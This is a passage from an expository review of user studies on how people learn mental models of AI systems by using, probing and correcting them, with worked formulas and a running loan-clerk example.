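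Bad decisions are just as ambiguous. A clerk who approves a loan on the system's mistaken advice may not know that the system is unreliable in such cases, or may know this but not have noticed that the case was unusual, as probably happened with the apartments. The clerk may also not know enough about lending to recognise the mistake, or may have decided that checking wasn't worth the time. Rismani and colleagues consider that decision reasonable when using a writing assistant.

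To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher could ask the clerk for their own judgement before showing the recommendation, then ask what the system will recommend, and then ask for a decision. But each extra question may change the decision. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each apartment's price before seeing the model, those who could see the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked closely at the apartment.

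## Learning a system by using and probing it

In a year of using the loan system, the bank clerk sees its decisions on thousands of applicants. But an approved borrower may not default until two years later, and the clerk never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Ordinary use therefore gives the clerk plenty of evidence about what the system will do, but much less about when to overrule it.

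### Five days with a music recommender

In 2012, Kulesza and colleagues gave 62 people an internet radio that chose songs. Only one of them knew any computer science. Users started a station by naming an artist, then steered it by rating songs, saying what was wrong with a song, or telling the radio to prefer or avoid certain words. Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on these controls. Thirty of them spent another 15 minutes learning how the radio worked, including how it compared the words that music charts and websites use to describe artists.

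Everyone took the same test on day 1 and day 5. Each of its six questions set a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and offered four actions to choose from. People also said how many options they could rule out, which gave a confidence value from 1 to 4.

score = sum over six questions of (+1 if right, −1 if wrong) × confidence

The score could range from −24 to +24. Someone with four right answers at confidence 3 and two wrong ones at confidence 2 would get 4 × 3 − 2 × 2 = 8.

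The group with the extra explanation scored higher on day 1 (p = 0.004) and on day 5 (p < 0.001). Neither group's average changed significantly between those days, although the researchers had asked everyone to use the radio for at least two hours and create three stations. The group without the explanation still became more confident that they understood the radio. Their average self-rating rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the other group's 5.3.

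It isn't surprising that use taught people so little here, because the radio never showed why it had picked a song and nobody told participants which test questions they had got wrong. When a station played a song they disliked, they couldn't easily tell whether the instructions were too vague or the library, which held only about 5,300 artists, had nothing better.

The test also favoured the group given the explanation. To write the extra tutorial, the researchers went through everything a user could do and described how the radio would respond, which is close to what the test covered. The result shows that people can learn an explanation like this in 15 minutes and remember it five days later. It is weaker evidence that they could work out anything the tutorial hadn't covered.

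Explanations may also help people learn from use. In the explained group, people who used the radio's controls more also improved more between the two tests (a correlation of 0.39), but the other group showed no such relationship (0.01). With about 30 people in each group, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. Kulesza and colleagues think that a better understanding led to better adjustments, but it is also plausible that making adjustments improved understanding. Someone who knows that unusual words steer the radio best can try "Merseybeat" instead of "oldies" and learn from the result. The researchers suggested giving explanations during use as well as before it, and later tried this with an email classifier.

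### Six weeks with an office display

*How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) reports a six-week study of eight staff in a university's human resources department. Screens outside four managers' doors showed how interruptible each manager was, on a scale from red to green. The system estimated this from sound, typing and other activity on the manager's computer. It had learned to do so from the managers' answers when it asked them every hour, for three months beforehand, how interruptible they were.

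In repeated interviews, the staff explained how they thought the system worked. Three believed it compared current activity with past averages, which was closest to the truth. Two thought it followed fixed rules, and two thought it recognised what the manager was doing and looked up how important that was. The last person thought the manager set the colour by hand. When the screen was red but the manager was free, this person supposed that the manager "hadn't hit the key". All eight kept basically the same explanation throughout.

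Their beliefs about details did change. By the end, people listed fewer inputs, and a larger share of them were correct. But the average number of correct inputs stayed at about two, so people had dropped wrong guesses without learning new facts.

They didn't always drop guesses for good reasons. One person ruled out cameras as "too Big Brother" and happened to be right. Another had a conversation in her manager's office, saw no change on the screen and concluded that the system didn't use sound. Her test was sensible, but her conclusion was wrong because the system combined sound with other signals. The clerk would make the same mistake by lowering an approved applicant's income from 60 to 55, seeing another approval and deciding that income doesn't matter. With a debt of 12, the score falls from 36 to 31, still far above the threshold of 10. A probe is most informative near the point where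 the output changes, but a new user doesn't know where that is.

One of the two office groups also saw up to three of the signals that had contributed most to the current estimate, but this had little effect. People had usually forgotten a signal they learned from the screen by the time of the next interview, except for sound. The person who thought the colour was set manually took the signals for the manager's justification of the chosen colour.

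The staff may have had little reason to learn more. They could already judge from an open door and the sound of voices whether to go in, and they reported relying on the display in only nine of the 43 surveys filled in at the doors. Eight people are also too few to show how common such stubborn beliefs are.

### Immediate feedback and simple errors

People can learn much faster than this when they find out immediately whether the system was right and when its errors follow a simple rule. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), people worked with an AI called Marvin, which judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Pressing a "compute" button instead gave the correct answer but earned nothing. People could not judge the objects themselves, so they could make money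 only by learning when Marvin failed.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour didn't matter. People did worse when the rule had two parts, such as "red squares and small circles", and generally did worse when the objects had more features.

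Bansal and colleagues also varied how strictly the errors followed the rule.

| Errors on objects that fit the rule | Errors on all other objects | Did people's choices improve? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | yes |
| 85% | 0% | yes |
| 70% | 0% | yes, but many were slow to trust Marvin |
| 85% | 15% | hardly; about half the choices were best |

People in the last condition may have understood more than their choices suggest. On an object outside the rule, accepting Marvin's answer earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the other conditions, and lost 16 cents about one time in seven. Someone who had worked out the rule might therefore still have preferred the button. The researchers also removed the worst-performing quarter of workers to exclude careless ones, so the results may overstate how well people learn in general.

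In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn what an AI's stated confidence indicates about its accuracy. In each of 50 trials, the 200 participants watched moving dots and saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its stated confidence. They then judged whether the answer was right and got immediate feedback. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning how confidence related to correctness.

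| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: higher when wrong | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain this with a model in which each person adjusts two numbers. One, *b*, is their general trust in the AI, and the other, *w*, is how much weight they give to its confidence:

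log-odds of trust = *b* + *w* × log-odds of the AI's confidence

The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). After each round, the person compares their trust with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

change in *b* = learning rate × (outcome − trust)

change in *w* = learning rate × (outcome − trust) × log-odds of the AI's confidence

On average, people started with *b* at about 0.60 and *w* at about 0.69. If the AI is 90% confident, its log-odds are 2.20, so the log-odds of trust are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which is a trust of 89%. If the AI is wrong and the learning rate is 0.18, *b* falls to 0.44 and *w* to 0.34, and the person's trust falls to 76% the next time the AI is 90% confident. A mistake at 50% confidence would lower *b* but leave *w* unchanged, because the log-odds of 50% are zero.

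People had to bring *w* below zero to learn the reversed condition. By Li and Steyvers's definition, 44% failed to learn, compared with under 15% in each of the other conditions. Those who failed ended with *w* near zero, so they had stopped believing that confidence meant accuracy but hadn't learned that higher confidence meant lower accuracy.

The task was unusually easy to learn, since someone who knew the pattern could be right 97% of the time. Most AI systems give a much less reliable signal of when they are wrong.

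Learning is less obvious in more ordinary tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed data from 240 people who used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 answers, people found out whether the AI was right and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. The rating didn't change in 67.3% of cases.

That may look like a refusal to learn, but even an ideal learner would often move very little. The benchmark in the study treats a person's starting belief as if it came from *S* earlier cases:

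new belief = (*S* × starting belief + successes) ÷ (*S* + successes + failures)

With a starting belief of 70% and *S* = 10, one success raises the belief to 8 ÷ 11, or about 73%. Someone who answers in round tens would still report 70%. Biswas and colleagues also note this rounding and warn that an unchanged report doesn't prove an unchanged belief. A single overall rating also can't show whether someone has learned which grammar questions the AI gets wrong.

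### Predicting an image classifier

Immediate feedback helps less when people can't see a pattern in the errors. In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label each of 60 images as related to baseball, and showed them its answer after each prediction. Most of the images that weren't of baseball showed other sports. In a 2019 experiment, members of the same group had found that people didn't improve with practice and tended to assume that the classifier saw things as they did.

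This time, half the design tested an aid, the "similar examples" kind of explanation. From the second block of 20 images onward, one group also saw the four images closest to the current one according to the classifier's own features.

| Block of 20 images | Correct predictions without neighbours | Correct predictions with neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.3 (not yet shown) |
| Second | 13.4 | 13.9 |
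| Third | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The classifier labelled 14 images correctly in every block, so someone who always predicted the correct label would have scored 14. People could easily have done this, since those without neighbours recognised baseball themselves about 98% of the time. After 40 images with feedback, they were still doing worse than if they had assumed the classifier was always right. Some of their small improvement may have come from learning to expect fewer errors.

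The neighbours helped, but it isn't clear what people learned from them. People predicted the classifier's choice better when more of the neighbours belonged to the class it was about to choose. They may just have gone with the majority of the pictures on the screen, and Glasgow and colleagues didn't test them again without the neighbours. Unexpectedly, the neighbours also made people worse at judging for themselves whether an image showed baseball, with accuracy falling from 99% to about 93%.

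Marvin's errors depended on shape and size, which anyone can see and name. The image classifier used 4,096 numbers computed by a neural network, and the researchers chose images whose neighbours often belonged to the other class. One participant wrote that the only thing that had changed during the experiment was "my confusion", but some still found useful clues. One of them decided that the field and the uniforms mattered more than bats and gloves.

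### Deciding which sentences need a better translation

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test closer to everyday use. Forty-five people listened to short French passages and read English translations by Whisper, a speech system from 2022. They could have any sentence retranslated by a professional. A language model then tried to answer a multiple-choice question using the English text. It answered all 16 questions correctly when given perfect translations, so translation errors caused its wrong answers.

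The reward for each passage started at 12 points and fell in proportion to the share of sentences that a person sent for retranslation. Missing an error that made the language model answer wrongly cost 6 points. For a passage of four sentences, this gives:

| Sentences sent | One sentence has a critical error | No critical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 12 |
| Only the faulty one | 9 | n/a |
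| Only a harmless one | −6 | 9 |
| The faulty one and a harmless one | 6 | n/a |
| All four | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a user thinks a sentence has probability *p* of containing a critical error. Sending it guarantees 9 points, while leaving it gives 12 × (1 − *p*) − 6 × *p* = 12 − 18*p* points on average. Sending the sentence therefore scores higher on average if *p* is more than one in six. A user who wants a high score has to judge how likely the system is to have failed and whether the failure matters for the question.

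Eleven of the 16 passages had a critical error. Someone who never sent anything would have scored 5 × 12 − 11 × 6 = −6 points, and someone who always sent everything would have scored 0. The participants averaged 45, well above both of these strategies but far below a perfect score, which would have been 159 if every passage had four sentences and at most one critical error.

People who were fluent in French or knew a fair amount improved as they went along, losing fewer points through missed errors and unnecessary requests. People with little French lost more points over time, apparently because they sent more and more sentences to be safe. If the questions came in a fixed order, easier ones at the end could explain some of the improvement, but not why only people who knew French improved.

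A fluent listener can hear that a translation is wrong without knowing anything about the system's usual mistakes, so a high score reflects skill at checking single answers as well as a sound mental model. The way participants were grouped makes the two harder to separate. Han and colleagues first asked people how good their French was, then moved some of them up or down according to how accurately they rated the system's translations during the study. This made people who were good at spotting errors more likely to end up in the higher groups.

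The errors people learned to catch also suggest that they were mostly checking outputs. They improved fastest on incomplete or unnatural English and on mistakes caused by noise or similar sounds. They did worst on errors linked to the topic. The system was worse at sport than at science, but few people seem to have noticed this and checked every passage about sport more carefully. Newer systems that write smoother English may offer fewer of the surface cues that people learned most easily.

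### Transcripts and highlighted errors

Han and colleagues also split the participants into three groups of 15. One had no aid, one saw a transcript of the French, and one saw highlights on likely errors in the English. The table gives average final scores, with the number of people in brackets.

| Aid | Little French | Intermediate | Fluent | Everyone | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
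| None | 39.6 (5) | 30.0 (5) | 71.0 (5) | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript | 34.0 (4) | 56.7 (6) | 54.2 (5) | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlights | 41.8 (4) | 34.1 (7) | 43.0 (4) | 38.5 | 70.0% |

The paper concludes that transcripts help people build better mental models, especially people with intermediate French. A transcript can show that the system misheard a word, which explains an odd translation. The improvement among intermediate users was statistically significant, but the comparison was between only six people and five. Fluent users did worse with transcripts, perhaps because they read instead of listening. Without any aid, people with little French outscored the intermediate group, which shows how unreliable averages of five people are.

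With highlights, people gave the most correct answers but had the lowest scores. They tended to send any sentence with a highlight, even if its errors had no effect on the answer. They relied too much on the highlights, even though this made them more cautious about the translation itself. The highlights were also better than a real app could provide, because the researchers made them by comparing the output with a correct English version.

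Everyone kept their aid on screen throughout, so these scores don't directly measure what people learned from it. Their performance might drop without the aid, as it did when Bin Rawshan and colleagues removed feature attributions.

### More control over what to explore

A clerk should learn more by probing the system than by waiting for the right applicants to turn up, but only if the clerk knows what to try. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tested one form of control with 64 students in Karlsruhe in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026). The students had 30 minutes to work out how a classifier used five features called A to E. Only A, B and C affected the outcome. The abstract names prevented students from relying on what they already knew.

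Each student could choose from ten cases and press a button to see ten counterfactuals, small changes that would flip the output. One group used fixed settings. A second group had sliders that moved at random before each request. The third group set the sliders themselves to make a feature more or less likely to change, or to exclude it. No student could enter their own case, so even the third group controlled only the search for counterfactuals.

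| Measure | Fixed | Random | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases and explanations requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Test score, out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Rated understanding, 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Satisfaction with explanations, 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

Control made people explore more, but they scored about the same as the fixed group on understanding the classifier. They weren't significantly more satisfied, and they were more frustrated and rated their own understanding lower. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the fixed group overestimated its understanding. The user-controlled group may also have seen more results it couldn't explain, because it tried more settings.

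The test had a question about which features mattered, three predictions of the classifier's output and two questions about which change would flip it. The paper seems to have swapped the results for the predictions and the flip questions, since it reports an average of 2.45 for the part with only two questions. If so, people got about 80% of the predictions right, compared with 50% for guessing. They probably learned something, but the study can't show how much because it had no test beforehand and no group without counterfactuals.

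The sliders also made a simple experiment complicated. To find out whether rent matters, the clerk would naturally change the rent and watch the decision. With the Karlsruhe interface, the clerk would have to exclude income and debt, request counterfactuals and interpret an error message if the program found none. Even that error would not show that rent is irrelevant, because rent might matter but be too weak to flip the decision alone. Kölmel and colleagues argue that many earlier studies gave the interactive group more information than the comparison group, which may explain why some of them found that interaction helped. That criticism of the experiments is fair, but a clerk probes mainly to get more informative cases.

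People sometimes probe a system without any special controls. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), several participants started with assumptions about an AI partner's ability and revised them as they watched it work. They probably chose who should do what partly to find out what the AI could do. The paper suggests letting people try different ways of dividing the work where mistakes have minor consequences.

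### Why use teaches in some studies and not others

Feedback on whether the system was right is probably important, but none of these experiments compared people who got it with people who didn't, so the evidence comes from comparing studies that also differ in many other ways. The image classifier study shows that feedback isn't enough, because people got it 60 times and learned little. The evidence on regular errors is better, since Bansal and colleagues changed how regular the errors were and kept the rest of the game the same.

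Prior knowledge can help or get in the way. Knowing French helped people notice bad translations. Believing that confidence means accuracy was useful until Li and Steyvers reversed the confidence signal. In the office study, the person who believed in manual control doubted that any computer could judge whether a manager was free, and interpreted everything on the screen in light of that doubt.

Some of the differences come from the tests. Every round of the dots task gave people practice at the same judgement that the researchers scored, while the music test included questions about the effects of controls that a listener might never have tried. Kulesza and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work in which people did learn the main features of a gesture recogniser by using it repeatedly. Someone who waves at a gesture recogniser sees immediately whether it has recognised the gesture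 and can repeat the movement slightly differently. Someone who asks a radio for livelier music has to wait for several songs and may still not know why they were chosen.

Delayed feedback makes it harder to know which decision caused a bad result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) reports that people blame the wrong AI suggestions when feedback comes late. But the study counted departures from a reference sequence of AI suggestions as errors, and some participants never encountered that sequence, so the amount of bias is uncertain. The paper recommends longer studies that also test people's mental models.

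The longer studies of chatbots so far have mostly recorded opinions. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and more useful with each session, whichever version they used. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), an eight-week study of beginners doing biology, people with access to language models instead became less convinced between week 2 and week 8 that the models had helped them. The models had often given them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and such mistakes may have been harder to overlook in practical work than in conversation. Over the same period, people who had only the internet became more convinced that a language model would have helped.

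## Learning a system by advising or correcting it

Advising the loan system, unlike using it, shows the clerk how it responds to correction. Suppose the system refuses an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 16, the clerk marks the refusal as a mistake, and the retrained system approves the applicant. Retraining could have lowered either the approval threshold from 10 to 7.5 or the debt multiplier from 2 to 1.8.

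| Applicant | Before the correction | Lower threshold | Lower multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debt 16 | 8, refuse | 8, approve | 11.2, approve |
| Income 18, debt 5 | 8, refuse | 8, approve | 9, refuse |

A clerk who also tries the second applicant learns which change took place, but one who only wanted the first approved will stop there and learn much less.

An adviser can easily make the mistake of looking only at a system's results. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) showed 17 students three records of a system learning to classify pictures made of nine black or white squares. The correct rule was that both top corners had to be white. In every record the system gave the same five answers, three wrong and then two right, and received the same labels. The first record had no explanations. The other two highlighted the squares that mattered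 most to each answer, and by the end the top corners were highlighted in one record but not in the other.

Without highlights, 35% of the students believed that the system had learned the correct rule. With highlights on the top corners, 65% believed it, and with highlights elsewhere, 12% did. The answers alone fit either rule, so an adviser who sees only answers can't tell which one the system learned, just as the students who saw no highlights couldn't.

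Teso and Kersting address this by letting people correct the explanation as well as the answer. If the system relied on an irrelevant square, their program makes copies of the picture with that square changed but the same label. The clerk could do something similar by submitting one approved applicant several times with different rents. In a test with simulated advisers, the system classified pictures of clothing in which a small patch revealed the label during training but not afterwards. Adding one altered copy per picture raised its accuracy from 48% to 82%. The test shows that such corrections can improve a system, but not that people learn from making them.

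Correcting a system may not teach people much if they can't see why it responds as it does. In the music recommender study, five days of use did not improve people's understanding, although they rated songs and adjusted their stations throughout.

### Correcting an email sorter

Three years after that study, some of the same researchers tested a program that explained itself and accepted corrections to its explanations. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, call it EluciDebug. It looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball. For each word and folder, it estimates how likely the word is to occur there:

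probability of a word in a folder = (virtual count + real count of the word) ÷ (virtual counts + real counts of all words)

The real count is how often the word occurs in messages someone has already put in the folder. The virtual count is an invented number of extra occurrences, usually one, which keeps the word's probability above zero even if it has never occurred there.

Suppose the program uses ten words and each folder contains 40 occurrences of them. "Stanley", as in ice hockey's Stanley Cup, occurs three times in hockey and never in baseball. With one virtual count per word, its probability is (1 + 3) ÷ (10 + 40) = 4/50 in hockey and 1/50 in baseball, a ratio of 4 to 1. If the user then makes "Stanley" more important to hockey, raising its virtual count there to 5, its probability in hockey becomes (5 + 3) ÷ (14 + 40) = 8/54, and the ratio rises to about 7.4 to 1.

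To sort a message, the program multiplies the probabilities of the message's words in each folder by that folder's share of all sorted messages, and picks the folder with the higher result. If the folders are equally full, a message whose only known word is "stanley" has an 80% chance of being about hockey before the correction and 88% after it. If the baseball folder held four times as many messages as the hockey folder and the word probabilities stayed the same, this would cancel out the original 4 to 1 odds for hockey, and the folders would tie.

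The correction also affects words the user didn't adjust. It raises the hockey total from 50 to 54, so every other word becomes slightly weaker evidence for hockey. Few people would guess this from the word "stanley" alone, but they might notice it in the program's predictions for other messages.

EluciDebug, which sorts messages into folders, shows users how their corrections change its predictions. It displays the words behind each prediction, with stronger evidence in larger type, and a chart of the folder sizes. Users can drag a bar to make a word more or less important, and can add or remove words. Arrows then show how much the program's confidence in each prediction has risen or fallen, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has changed. Kulesza and colleagues expected people to ignore explanations they couldn't use, so they let users adjust each word's importance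 in the same chart that displays it.

Forty people used the full program and 37 others used a reduced version. None of them had more than introductory programming experience. The reduced version gave no explanations, and users could correct it only by labeling messages with the folder they belonged in. Both versions started with five sorted messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones. People had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

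Afterwards, everyone read three short messages about swimming and tennis and imagined a program that had learned only from them. They then said where it would put 12 new messages, and why. Kulesza and colleagues scored only the reasons, because people could get the predictions right by guessing. The test therefore measured how well people could describe the system.

| What decided the prediction | Labels only | Full program | Maximum |
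|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious word | 6.7 | 7.3 | 8 |
| A word with no obvious link to the topic | 2.8 | 6.8 | 8 |
| The number of messages in each folder | 0.6 | 1.8 | 8 |
| Total | 10.4 | 15.8 | 24 |

The total was 52% higher with the full program. (The parts for the labels-only group add up to 10.1, so one of the published averages must be slightly off.)

Most of the difference comes from the words with no obvious link to the topic, and the comparison on those words was unfair. During the test, only the people who had used the full program received a chart of important words like the one they had used, so they could look up a word that the others had to work out from the three messages. The chart didn't show folder sizes, and on questions about those sizes the same people averaged 1.8 out of 8, not significantly better than the labels-only group (p = 0.099). They may have learned from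 the program that any word can count as evidence, but the study can't separate this from the effect of reading the chart.

The full program explained its predictions and accepted corrections to words, while the reduced one did neither, so either feature could have produced the higher score. Both groups also advised the program, so the study doesn't compare advising a program with only using it.

### Better training with less understanding

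Kulesza and colleagues measured the accuracy of the finished sorters with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of messages the program put in a folder that belong there, and recall is the share of messages belonging in a folder that the program put there. A perfect sorter scores 1 on both.

| Words the sorter could use | Labels only | Full program |
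|---|---|---|
| The list in the program | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| All words in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

In the first row, the reduced version always used the ten most informative words, while people with the full program could edit the list and, on average, added 34.5 words and removed 8.2. For the second row, the researchers retrained the sorters after the experiment on every word in the messages that people had labelled. The labels-only group had labelled 182 messages each, compared with 47 for the others, and their sorters now did better.

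Each label or change to a word by people with the full program raised their sorter's F1 score by an average of 0.34 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for the labels-only group. This larger gain per action is useful when there are few messages to label or little time. When there are plenty of messages and time, labelling without knowing how the program works can produce a better sorter.

So the group that understood the program less well had provided the data for the more accurate sorter. Kulesza and colleagues do report a weak correlation of 0.28 between people's understanding and the accuracy of their sorters. But they calculated it across both groups, and the group with the full program scored higher on both understanding and accuracy, so the correlation could exist even if understanding made no difference within either group.

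### Explanation without correction, and correction without explanation

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) varied explanations and feedback separately, using the same kind of email. People reviewed 20 predictions, with or without highlights on the three most influential words. Some could give no feedback, some could correct or confirm each label, and some could name three words that the model should use. There were two experiments with 180 people each, one using a model that was right about 76% of the time and the other using a model that was right about 94% of the time.

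The researchers measured understanding only by asking people how much they agreed with the statement "I understand how this model makes decisions". With the better model, people who saw highlights agreed slightly more, while the chance to give feedback made no significant difference (p = 0.88). With the worse model, neither feature had a significant effect. These are self-ratings, so they can't show whether explanation or correction caused the higher test scores in the EluciDebug study.

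The study isn't a fair test of learning by advising either. The feedback had no effect during the session, so people never saw the model respond to it. They believed the model would learn from it after the 20th email.

At the end, people also predicted how the model would label four emails, including one it had already got wrong. The researchers wanted to know whether people expected the model to change. This table shows how many people expected the worse model to get that email right the second time.

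| Feedback people could give | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 43% |
| Labels | 80% | 86% |
| Important words | 90% | 73% |

The answers from people who had given feedback can't be scored as right or wrong, because those people expected an update that never came. The first row is more informative because those groups gave no feedback, so the model had nothing to learn from and would have repeated its mistake. More than half of these people expected it to correct itself. One explained that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms". Fewer of the people who saw highlights expected this, but with 30 people in each group the difference could be due to chance.

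The experiments provide more evidence on whether explanations help people give good advice. When Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback afterwards, feedback on labels raised the worse model's accuracy by 7.1 percentage points and feedback on words raised it by 9.7. Showing people highlights changed these gains by less than 0.2 points. This suggests that EluciDebug's users got more out of each action because they could correct words, not because they had read explanations. However, three highlighted words explain much less than EluciDebug's charts.

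### When agreement looks like understanding

Kim, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Explanatory Efficacy on Human Affect and Workload Through Interactive Process*, reported that people understood a film recommender better if they could correct its explanations. The program listed the features behind each recommendation, such as the genre or an actor, with a weight from 0 to 100. Only 12 of the 24 participants could change the weights. All 24 could click "Like" or "Dislike", so those who couldn't change the weights were also giving feedback.

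After each set of recommendations, people judged whether ten explanations were correct and rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 9:

understanding = sum of (+1 if judged correct, −1 if judged incorrect) × confidence

Someone who was completely confident that every explanation was correct would score +90. But the score measures whether people agreed with the explanations. People can agree with an explanation they have misunderstood, or understand one and think the system is wrong about their taste.

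Correcting a system makes this problem worse. Suppose a recommender suggests *Deadpool* partly because it has inferred that the user likes horror, and the user lowers the weight on horror. Later explanations will mention horror less, and the user will agree with them more, although the user's mental model may not have changed. In Norman's notation, the system *t* has moved closer to the user's mental model *M(t)*.

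Kim and colleagues then combined this score with the number of recommendations people liked. The combined score was significantly higher in the group that could change the weights, and the other group's understanding did not improve significantly. According to the published formula, the combined score is the number of likes multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−90 × understanding))

This is almost exactly 1 for any positive whole number for understanding. If the researchers used the formula as printed, the combined score for anyone who agreed with the explanations on balance is practically the number of likes. The result is good evidence that people prefer recommendations they can adjust, but very little evidence about whether they understood the recommender.

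If a clerk trains a system until it makes the same decisions the clerk would, the clerk can predict it by deciding each case personally. Such a system is useful in practice because it is less likely to surprise the clerk, but a higher prediction score may then come from a change in the system rather than in what the clerk knows about it. A fair test of an adviser's understanding therefore has to include cases where the adviser and the system disagree.

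### Teaching a robot with and without seeing it act

The best objective evidence comes from an experiment in which everyone taught a robot but only some saw what it had learned. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) had 26 university staff and students teach a simulated robot to cross a grid. In each round, people steered it to one of two goals five times. The program used these demonstrations to estimate which squares were worth reaching, then planned a route from every square. Teaching ended after ten rounds, or earlier if the robot could reach a goal from more than 95% of squares.

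After each round, one group watched five simulated runs of the robot acting on its own. The runs included successes and failures in about the same proportion as across the whole grid. The other group saw only the percentage of squares from which the robot reached a goal. After the first and last rounds, everyone predicted the robot's next move from five random squares, and which goal, if any, it would reach from five others.

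| Correct predictions out of 5 | First round, no runs shown | First round, runs shown | Last round, no runs shown | Last round, runs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next move | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Goal | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

Guessing among the three answers about the goal would give a score of 1.7. After five demonstrations, people who hadn't seen the robot act scored barely higher, so the demonstrations alone had taught them almost nothing about where it would go. People who had seen five runs did much better. Both groups' robots had received the same number of demonstrations by then, so the difference probably comes from watching the runs. However, some of the test squares may have been on routes that people had just seen, which would have made those questions easier.

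Both groups predicted significantly better by the last round, even the one that never saw a run. One member of that group said they predicted better by remembering how the robot had been trained. But the robots had also become easier to predict. By the end, nearly all of them reached a goal from most squares, so people could do well by assuming that the robot would do what they had taught it. The last round's test was also easier for the group that saw runs, because everyone in it ended up with a robot that succeeded from every square, while four people in the other group did not.

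The study was small, and a processing error removed six people's goal predictions. Most participants rated their experience of robotics at or above the middle of the scale, so they weren't complete beginners. People who saw the robot act still predicted it better on every measure, but they did not rate their understanding of what it had learned significantly higher.

The runs also helped people decide what to teach next. One participant who was shown only the percentage "saw no change" in it and gave up. Another, who watched the runs, realised that the robot wouldn't learn to reach the goal from one side of the grid if all the demonstrations came from the other side.

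A learner can also show its progress during a demonstration. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. In some versions, when the teacher picked up an object, the learner first moved toward the bin it predicted. In some conditions, this movement gave teachers a more accurate idea of how much the learner knew.

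A teacher may accurately estimate that the learner sorts 70% of objects correctly without knowing which ones it will get wrong. People also have to understand the signal. In a second study, a real robot looked at the bin it predicted, and some people thought it was acknowledging them. The signal worked better when the researchers had told people what it meant.

### Teaching well without being able to predict

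An adviser can learn how to change a system, how to predict its current behaviour, or both. Suppose the clerk finds that the loan system barely reacts to one correction but changes noticeably after five similar ones. The clerk now knows something about how to teach it, but may not be able to predict its decision on the next applicant. Another clerk who has the formula on a card can predict every decision, but may not know how a correction would change the formula.

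*Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) tested the first kind of knowledge. In the study, 150 people taught a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a sudoku-like puzzle played with tokens of different colours, shapes and sizes. They showed the robot three tokens per round, for up to 25 rounds. Three blue tokens taught it the concept "blue", and three tokens of different shapes taught it that shapes could all differ. People had to discover for themselves that the robot learned this way.

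They also wrote down what they meant to teach. The robot didn't receive this sentence, but a language model compared it with what the robot had learned:

mismatch = 1 − (learned concepts that the person intended ÷ all learned concepts)

If someone meant to teach "large" but showed three small tokens, the robot learned "small" and the mismatch was 1. The mismatch was also set to 1 if the robot learned nothing.

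The formula doesn't quite match the paper's examples. In one of them, a person intends to teach different shapes and different colours, but the tokens have three colours and only two shapes, so the robot learns only about colours. The formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, which means a perfect match, but the paper gives 0.5. The program may have divided by the number of intended concepts instead.

Each group of 50 people received different feedback after every round. The last column shows how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that they had a correct mental model of how the robot learned.

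| Feedback | Teaching score, out of 13 | Rated mental model |
|---|---|---|
| How far the robot had learned what the person intended | 10.52 | 2.06 |
| Whether the robot had learned anything | 9.54 | 2.24 |
| None | 8.88 | 2.28 |

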